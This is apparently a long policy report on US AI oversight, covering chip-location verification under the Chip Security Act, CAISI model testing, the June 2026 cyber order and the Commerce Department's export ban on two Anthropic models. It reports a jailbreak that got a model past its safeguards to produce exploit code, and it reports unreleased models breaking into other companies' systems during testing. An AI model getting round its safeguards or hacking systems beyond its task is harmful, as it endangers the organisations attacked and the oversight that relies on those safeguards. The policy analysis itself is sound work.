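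A missing reply is harder to interpret than a late one, because the chip might be broken, switched off, disconnected for security reasons, or smuggled into China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that timing shows little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The government would also need a list of which chips should reply, just as nuclear inspectors need records of the material they check, and a rule for what the owner must do when a chip doesn't reply.

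Avellar and Grunewald propose using timing as a continuous first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. They rate timing as highly effective and not invasive, and on-site inspections as effective but labour-intensive. They also describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men hid the smuggling of servers to China by showing inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. Such replicas couldn't sign a cryptographic challenge, even if their stickers might fool an inspector.

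Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is computing or for whom. An H100 in Malaysia would return the same result whether it was running workloads for a local bank or training a model for ByteDance. BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule concerns that difference, so location checks could enforce only part of American export policy.

### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, lists Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among the original cosponsors in its endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026).

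Another cosponsor, Jay Obernolte, objected in 2024 to the legal basis of Biden's reporting duty. He is one of the clearer examples in Congress of someone who supports export controls but opposed that duty.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The Super Micro indictment had come a week earlier.

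Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later text for the House defence bill in June. It covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, as long as the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. Ordinary central processors and network switches are exempt. If the bill became law in late December 2026 with these deadlines, the Commerce Department would have to:

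- report to Congress on its planned mechanisms within 210 days, or by July 2027
- propose rules within 270 days, or by September 2027
- issue final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips within a year, or by December 2027
- finish its first study of stronger mechanisms within two years, or by December 2028, and repeat the study annually for three years.

The bill does not require timed replies. Commerce could instead accept regular audits at the customer's site, or regular attestations from American companies that keep control of their chips abroad. It could also vary the requirement by region and company. A large American cloud company might therefore never have to connect its chips to a landmark server, while a new reseller in Southeast Asia might have to connect all of them.

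The rule would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries, so a chip already abroad would need a mechanism only if it changed hands or moved.

Congress weakened the bill as it went along:

| | 2025 drafts | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First requirement for exported chips** | Within 180 days, later changed to one year | Within one year | Within one year |
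| **Reporting diversion or tampering** | Licence holders must report credible information | Final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | Final rule may include one |
| **Stronger mechanisms** | Commerce must require those it considers appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill passes. Rehman wants a treaty to pause AI development and claims no legal expertise, but the bill's text supports the calculation. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections could give a dishonest owner time to prepare, and wants some inspections to be random or at very short notice.

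The reporting duty matters most, because checks would do little to help BIS if nobody had to report the results. A stronger version of the duty may have survived elsewhere. The Standard describes the bill in early December as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect their chips have reached prohibited users. The act was in the Senate's defence bill and due to go into the final package, but negotiators had not yet published the wording.

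The administration favoured location verification before it took any position on the bill. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan directs officials to explore the idea, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Huizenga as saying that the administration gave the bill's sponsors technical help.

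### Objections from Nvidia and China

In 2025, Nvidia publicly objected mainly to measures stronger than location checks. Some commentators and policymakers had suggested kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

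This is a strong argument against a kill switch, since anyone who stole control of it could shut down data centres in many countries at once. It is much weaker against a signed reply, which gives the server no control over the chip. Huizenga's text also avoids the problem because it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that disable a chip outside a permitted area. Software for location checks could still have security flaws, and the bill directs Commerce to prioritize reducing that risk in any stronger mechanisms.

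Chinese officials have had a similar worry about American chips. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The H20 was legal to sell in China, and a location check would not have flagged one there, but the complaint shows how tracking could still make some customers prefer Chinese chips.

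A former congressman makes the commercial argument against tracking in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same would happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales show that China is building an alternative, but no law yet required tracking, so they don't show that tracking would help China do so. Huizenga's text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

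CAIS Action Fund expects tracking to help exports. Without it, the group argues, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that send buyers to Chinese suppliers and generous licensing that makes smuggling easy. If BIS could see where chips ended up, it could approve more sales. The argument is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the main concern is diversion, but not for sales to Chinese companies that the government would refuse even if it knew where the chips were.

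Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026 on different grounds, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's own staff in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

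Nvidia already had software that could do much of the checking. In 2025 it introduced an opt-in tool for monitoring data-centre chips, now called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, after the Megaspeed affair and three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, the company made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

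Fleet Intelligence combines operating data from servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that Fleet Intelligence is a lightweight program on the customer's servers, not a GPS unit or remote switch inside the chip. The program sends basic information about the chips and servers to a cloud platform run by Nvidia, which customers can use to produce evidence of compliance.

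This makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible, but the system is still small. It covers just over 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, together they would provide about 1.5 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply. It also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose a customer if it catches a smuggler.

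### From export checks to a domestic register

The same method could work in Texas, because distance from a server limits how quickly a chip can reply there, just as it does in Malaysia. To use it for domestic oversight, the government would first need a register of chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce record the location and current user of each covered product, but Commerce's power to demand that information applies to products exported or transferred abroad.

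A domestic register could replace part of the old reporting duty. If it listed 101,000 H100s at one company's sites, BIS would know the company might have a cluster that was reportable under BIS's 2024 proposal. BIS would still have to ask how the chips were connected.

A register would also help investigators catch smugglers who buy from American resellers. If a seller had registered a chip at a data centre in Ohio and the chip stopped responding, investigators could start looking for it before it appeared in China. Senator Elizabeth Warren's narrower version of the policy would require tags on "any chip that leaves the United States", according to Eastland, but a smuggler who hides an export from the authorities is unlikely to tag the chip first.

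The old worry about giving adversaries a "target list" would apply even more to a domestic register, because it would cover far more than the largest clusters. But the register could leave out companies' security measures and test results.

### Adding a meter

A register would show how much computing a company could do, but not whether it had trained a model above a compute threshold. In 90 days, a cluster of 101,000 H100s could complete three training runs at the 10^26 threshold, or it could answer millions of users' questions without training anything. To tell the difference, the government would need workload metering, which records how a chip is used as well as where it is.

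A simple meter could add up chip-hours, which would at least give an upper limit on the size of any training run. To identify a particular run, it would also need records of which chips worked together and for which customer. Checking that a job was training, rather than answering users, would require still more information or access. Avellar and Grunewald include a modest step in this direction among their export checks, in which auditors would examine how much computing capacity cloud companies had provided to each customer. They rate this check as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

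An early version of the Chip Security Act came closer to metering. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, lists "workload verification methods" among the subjects for Commerce to study. Huizenga's June 2026 text omits that phrase but still lets Commerce study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of covered chips, which might include a check on workloads. Any stronger mechanism that Commerce then required under the act would apply to exports.

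Companies may also build the tools without a law. CAIS Action Fund points out that chips already transmit a lot of data on their temperature and power use, which can suggest how heavily they are being used. Nvidia could make its software a condition of sale in the United States, as it has for neoclouds abroad, and a later government could ask for the data. There is no sign that Nvidia wants to do this, and its American customers would probably object.

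*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a far more powerful device, a secure processor that could enforce rules on the chip itself. Authorities could then govern chips remotely and might not need to know where they are. Such a device is much closer to what Nvidia warned about in 2025 than a timed reply is. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require the processor or the kind of physical change needed to add it.

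### Who would have the authority?

Huizenga's text says that nothing in it may be construed to direct Commerce to apply its requirements to covered products in the United States. This clause is not in the July 2025 draft. It was added over the following eleven months, probably to reassure people who feared that tracking would spread to American data centres.

The clause only rules out reading the act as an instruction to track chips domestically; it does not forbid such tracking. Another clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. BIS could probably still use the Defense Production Act to survey companies about where their chips are, as it did in 2024. But that power would not obviously let BIS make companies install location software or meters. Congress would almost certainly have to pass another law to allow that.

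Turning export tracking into domestic oversight would require a register of American chips, a way to meter their work, and a law that allowed both. The Chip Security Act provides none of these for chips in the United States. It could still make them easier to add later, because Nvidia would have tested the software on many more chips and BIS would have experience investigating failed checks. However, the objections to Biden's reporting duty were mostly about federal power and secrecy, which better software would not address.

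### Using the records to verify a treaty

Supporters who look beyond export controls usually have an international agreement in mind. Avellar and Grunewald present export enforcement as a chance to test mechanisms that could later support such agreements, while improving enforcement in the meantime. Tee and Happel hope their work will help with international AI governance. Rehman wants the record of exported chips to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty.

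A complete record of exports would be useful, but it would cover at most 28 percent of the world's AI compute if, as Epoch AI estimates, 72 percent is in the United States. It would also miss the chips that China makes itself and those that smugglers have already delivered. China would be unlikely to accept limits on its training runs if it could not check American ones, so a treaty would need a register of chips in the United States and probably some metering.

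The two governments would also have to agree on who runs the servers and who certifies the keys. An export-control system can rely on American servers and Nvidia's record of its chips. Chinese officials, who already suspect Nvidia's hardware of containing backdoors, would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement as proof that an American company had kept its promises. A treaty would need equipment that both sides could examine, and Huawei's chips would also have to respond to challenges.

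The bill's supporters mostly make their public case without mentioning any of this. FDD Action calls the bill a way to protect America's lead in an arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. CAIS Action Fund, despite its background in AI safety, also bases its case almost entirely on competition with China. It promises that the system would not enable government surveillance and emphasises that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are.

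That promise is fair for the location check, which can leave the customer's data and models private. It is less reassuring about the record of users and locations that Commerce could keep. Someone who supports the bill because they want to stop smuggling can reasonably accept that record for chips abroad and oppose one at home, as the June text does. A supporter who hopes for a treaty would eventually have to ask these anti-smuggling supporters to accept checks on American chips.

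## Testing frontier models in the name of security

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department more information about American chips abroad. The department knows much less about the models American companies build at home. Since January 2025, the federal government has mostly relied on developers to voluntarily let its experts test their models.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

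The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. The next year the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick announced in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But he also gave CAISI the security mission of studying "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and foreign influence through rivals' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's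 *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

Most of the work stayed the same. CAISI remained part of NIST and became companies' main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had defended Biden's order, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Biden's order had listed deception to escape human control among the dangers of advanced models, but Lutnick did not include it in his examples.

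The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made CAISI the lead agency for assessing the national security risks of AI models. It also told regulators to explore using evaluations of AI systems when they apply existing law, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models that September.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the plan. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), CAISI can test a model before and after release, if necessary in a classified setting and with experts from other agencies. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations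 by then, some of them on unreleased models.

The five companies do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware counts every major American developer as a participant. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. It is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was out as director within four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

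### Mythos and the abandoned draft

The administration wanted more than CAISI's agreements because of Mythos, the Anthropic model that David Feith described to senators as a warning about cyberattacks. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed its plan to expand the preview to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

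The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering an executive order that would require models to be reviewed before release. Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The much milder draft that followed in May described the review as voluntary and ruled out licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

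Trump still called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. He signed a revised order with little publicity less than two weeks later, on 2 June (The Washington Times, 2026). The final order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Some had asked for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

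The signed order does not mention China, but it opens with the same premise as the hawks' case against domestic rules. Trump attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026)). The industry's complaint about slower releases is more persuasive to someone who thinks a Chinese rival is a few months behind.

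The toy model of the American lead assigned the reporting duty a delay of 0.1 months. If a developer waited out the whole review before releasing a finished model, the signed order's 30 days would add about one month, ten times the delay from the duty Trump revoked. The May draft's 90 days would add about three months, the same delay that the toy model assigned to licensing, the outcome that critics of reporting feared. By that measure, hawks had a better reason to fight the May draft than to fight quarterly reports.

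These estimates are upper limits, because the review is voluntary and a developer can run its own tests at the same time. A later release would also delay Chinese developers who distill the model, since they can't start until it is released.

### How the June order works

Section 3 of the order begins by giving the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how good a model is at cyber operations. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level, after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

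A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let companies that run critical infrastructure use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A Treasury-led clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

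Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for an approval system, but the order expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The clause also does not cover a reporting duty like Biden's, because that duty let companies train and release models without permission.

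Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system voluntary in form but emphasises how much machinery it creates. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests it could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. Critics of Biden's order made a similar prediction about its reporting requirement. The prediction is at least as plausible here, because an agency that already examines models before release is closer to deciding whether they can be released than an office that receives quarterly reports.

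On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a proposal asking for a civilian agency, CAISI, to oversee the safety of frontier models, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the order (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The order instead has the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu would bring in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. They have the necessary clearances and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, though the extra step would take time.

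### What has happened since August

The White House finished its framework for the voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had told officials to design it "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August, according to sources cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

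The public hasn't seen them either. The administration decided to show the framework only to companies taking part (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)), and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said that:

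- a covered model must be closed-source and state of the art, and must pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions
- open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework
- during the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it
- officials encouraged companies to share models that are as close as possible to release, not early-stage ones.

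The review could burden developers more than it appears to, because it limits employees' access. A developer that uses its new model to help build the next one would lose some of that help for up to a month.

Some people who usually dislike regulation have complained about the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't know the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a related worry that the government may be quietly choosing which companies get a head start. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them and avoid the designation. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners, which Liu wants NIST to publish.

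Biden's reporting requirement was more open in this respect. BIS would have kept companies' reports confidential, but the threshold of 10^26 operations was published in the Federal Register, so a developer could work out for itself whether it was covered. Under the June order, a developer has to ask the NSA. The order gives officials much more of the discretion that some conservatives had feared they would abuse.

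The government has also told the public less about its test results. Administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This helps explain the missing results that Ro Khanna complained about in August.

The best-known case under the system so far is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber capabilities. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it before release. He said that participation was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not raised anything the company needed to change.

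The Next Web (2026) considers this weak reassurance because the government had no power to insist on changes. It is hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers tested, since they may have found OpenAI's safeguards good enough or may have missed a problem. Officials can still have influence without legal power, however. In July Altman had said that OpenAI made many changes during talks with American officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

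Google joined in on 30 September, when it announced that it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts (The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). So the leading developers do take part, but it is less clear how freely, since Washington had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in June.

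### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

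The second promise is a response to the summer's incidents, and it adds to the June order. A review in the last month before release might come too late to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. An auditor who checks how a company runs its own experiments could prevent one. But neither promise obliges a company to tell the government which models it is training. The accord also appears to have no legal force, and Trump has described it as the industry regulating itself, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

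The two voluntary schemes also differ in who participates. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta signed the accord but was not part of the May agreements. Nolan reports that in early August Meta became the third developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI. The announcement gave it no timetable or oversight powers,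 and nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

Clayton said the group would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he pointed to finance, where regulators and companies worked out risk models together. That cooperation is possible partly because the law also lets financial regulators demand banks' data. The comparison therefore supports stronger rules than Trump has accepted, since he has ruled out federal AI regulation.

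### Testing compared with the revoked duty

| | Biden's reporting duty, with BIS's proposed schedule | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | An agreement between CAISI and the developer | The NSA director's finding that a model's cyber ability is above a secret level |
| **Timing** | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
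| **Information obtained** | Training plans, clusters, security of model weights, results of companies' own tests | Results of the government's tests, often with safeguards removed | Results of the government's tests and access to the model |
| **Legal force** | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Sees training before a model exists?** | Yes | Access begins with a model to test | Only if a developer volunteers its plans |

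A supporter of Trump's approach could argue that security testing is better than the compute reporting it replaced. Training compute is only a crude guide to what a model can do, while a benchmark measures the ability directly, so it could catch a small, efficient model like o3-mini that falls below a compute threshold. Government testers can also find dangers that a company's own tests missed or didn't cover.

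This is convincing for closed models nearly ready for release, but less so for dangers other than cyberattacks. The June order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen might not qualify. The framework may be broader, since it reportedly refers to national security risks in general. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements.

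The gap for open models is harder to defend. The reporting duty covered open and closed models alike. An early review would be worth more for an open model, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy. Chinese companies publish most of their best models, and American companies that want to compete with them would not welcome a month's delay.

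### What happens before the last 30 days

The government would have had much earlier notice of a training run under BIS's proposal than under the June order. Suppose a company decides in early April to start a large training run on 1 September, expects to finish it at the end of November, and plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 January. BIS's proposal would have required the company to report the run by 15 April. Under the June order, the government's access would begin on 2 December at the earliest, seven and a half months later.

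If the company keeps the model for its own use, it has no planned release from which to count back 30 days. It can still ask the NSA for a designation, but it has little reason to. Senator Jim Banks is worried about these unreleased models.

A developer could voluntarily narrow this gap, because the order allows it to discuss models "under development", but officials have reportedly asked for models close to release. That makes sense if the aim is to test the product that users and attackers will get. It also means that the NSA learns about a model's abilities after the developer has paid for training and has strong reasons to release it soon.

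Early notice could have been useful even though BIS had no power to stop the run in the timetable and there would have been no finished model to test before 2 December. The NSA could have used the seven months to prepare tests, hire people and ask how the company would guard the weights. Such preparation matters more when the review is short. The Congressional Research Service says the order's possible weaknesses include a review too short to identify the risks, narrow criteria and developers who decline to take part. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets.

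Testing also doesn't show who owns the large clusters, information officials would want if a war cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. It does little to show which company protects its model weights worst, but Trump addressed that problem separately in a memorandum on 5 June. He directed defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, and that work could include joint testing and technical help. Companies that accept may benefit more from this than they would have from submitting a written report to BIS.

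Nancy Mace's objection to reporting, that the government might not keep companies' secrets safe, also applies to testing. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could make federal systems a target under the June order. It also expects participating developers to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. A model with its safeguards removed is more useful to a thief than an estimate of how many operations went into training it. Accepting the NSA's reviews therefore means accepting a larger security risk than BIS's reports posed.

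Reporting and testing would work well together. The NSA could use compute reports to learn which companies to approach and when to expect a model, then use the benchmark to judge whether the model deserved concern. This would also give the framework a definite starting point, which it lacks until someone defines "state of the art". The June order's clause against licensing would not prevent a reporting requirement, but the order provides no power to demand reports, so BIS would have to use the Defense Production Act again or get a new law from Congress.

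## When export-control power was used on an American model

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, with its voluntary reviews and its clause against licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

### From release to ban and back

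Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that it required a licence for exports of either model to any destination or any "foreign person", threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

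Allies lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute was in the middle of testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its terms, quoted by Tech Policy Press, let a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

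### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Using the jailbreak, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, this jailbreak didn't give China any new capability.

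Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the ban, described only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. It also said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and that the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

To get the ban lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its staff, and some of its computing power.

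According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, so it is weaker evidence than a report from CAISI. Anthropic does have some outside support on the jailbreak. The R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's researchers had asked the model what "normal defenders would ask AI".

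### The government's account

An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration said that the jailbreak opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities and that Anthropic did not take seriously the requests to fix it. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

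A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details when they asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Most of what outsiders know about these calls comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications.

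Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the June ban as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The suspicion is reasonable, but Amazon's report also raised a real security question for officials.

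### How use inside the United States can be an export

Export law covers technical information as well as goods. The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

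Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

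The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

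### What lawyers doubted

Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

Lawyers also questioned whether using a model is an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Rozenshtein, that is why the House thought it necessary to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January.

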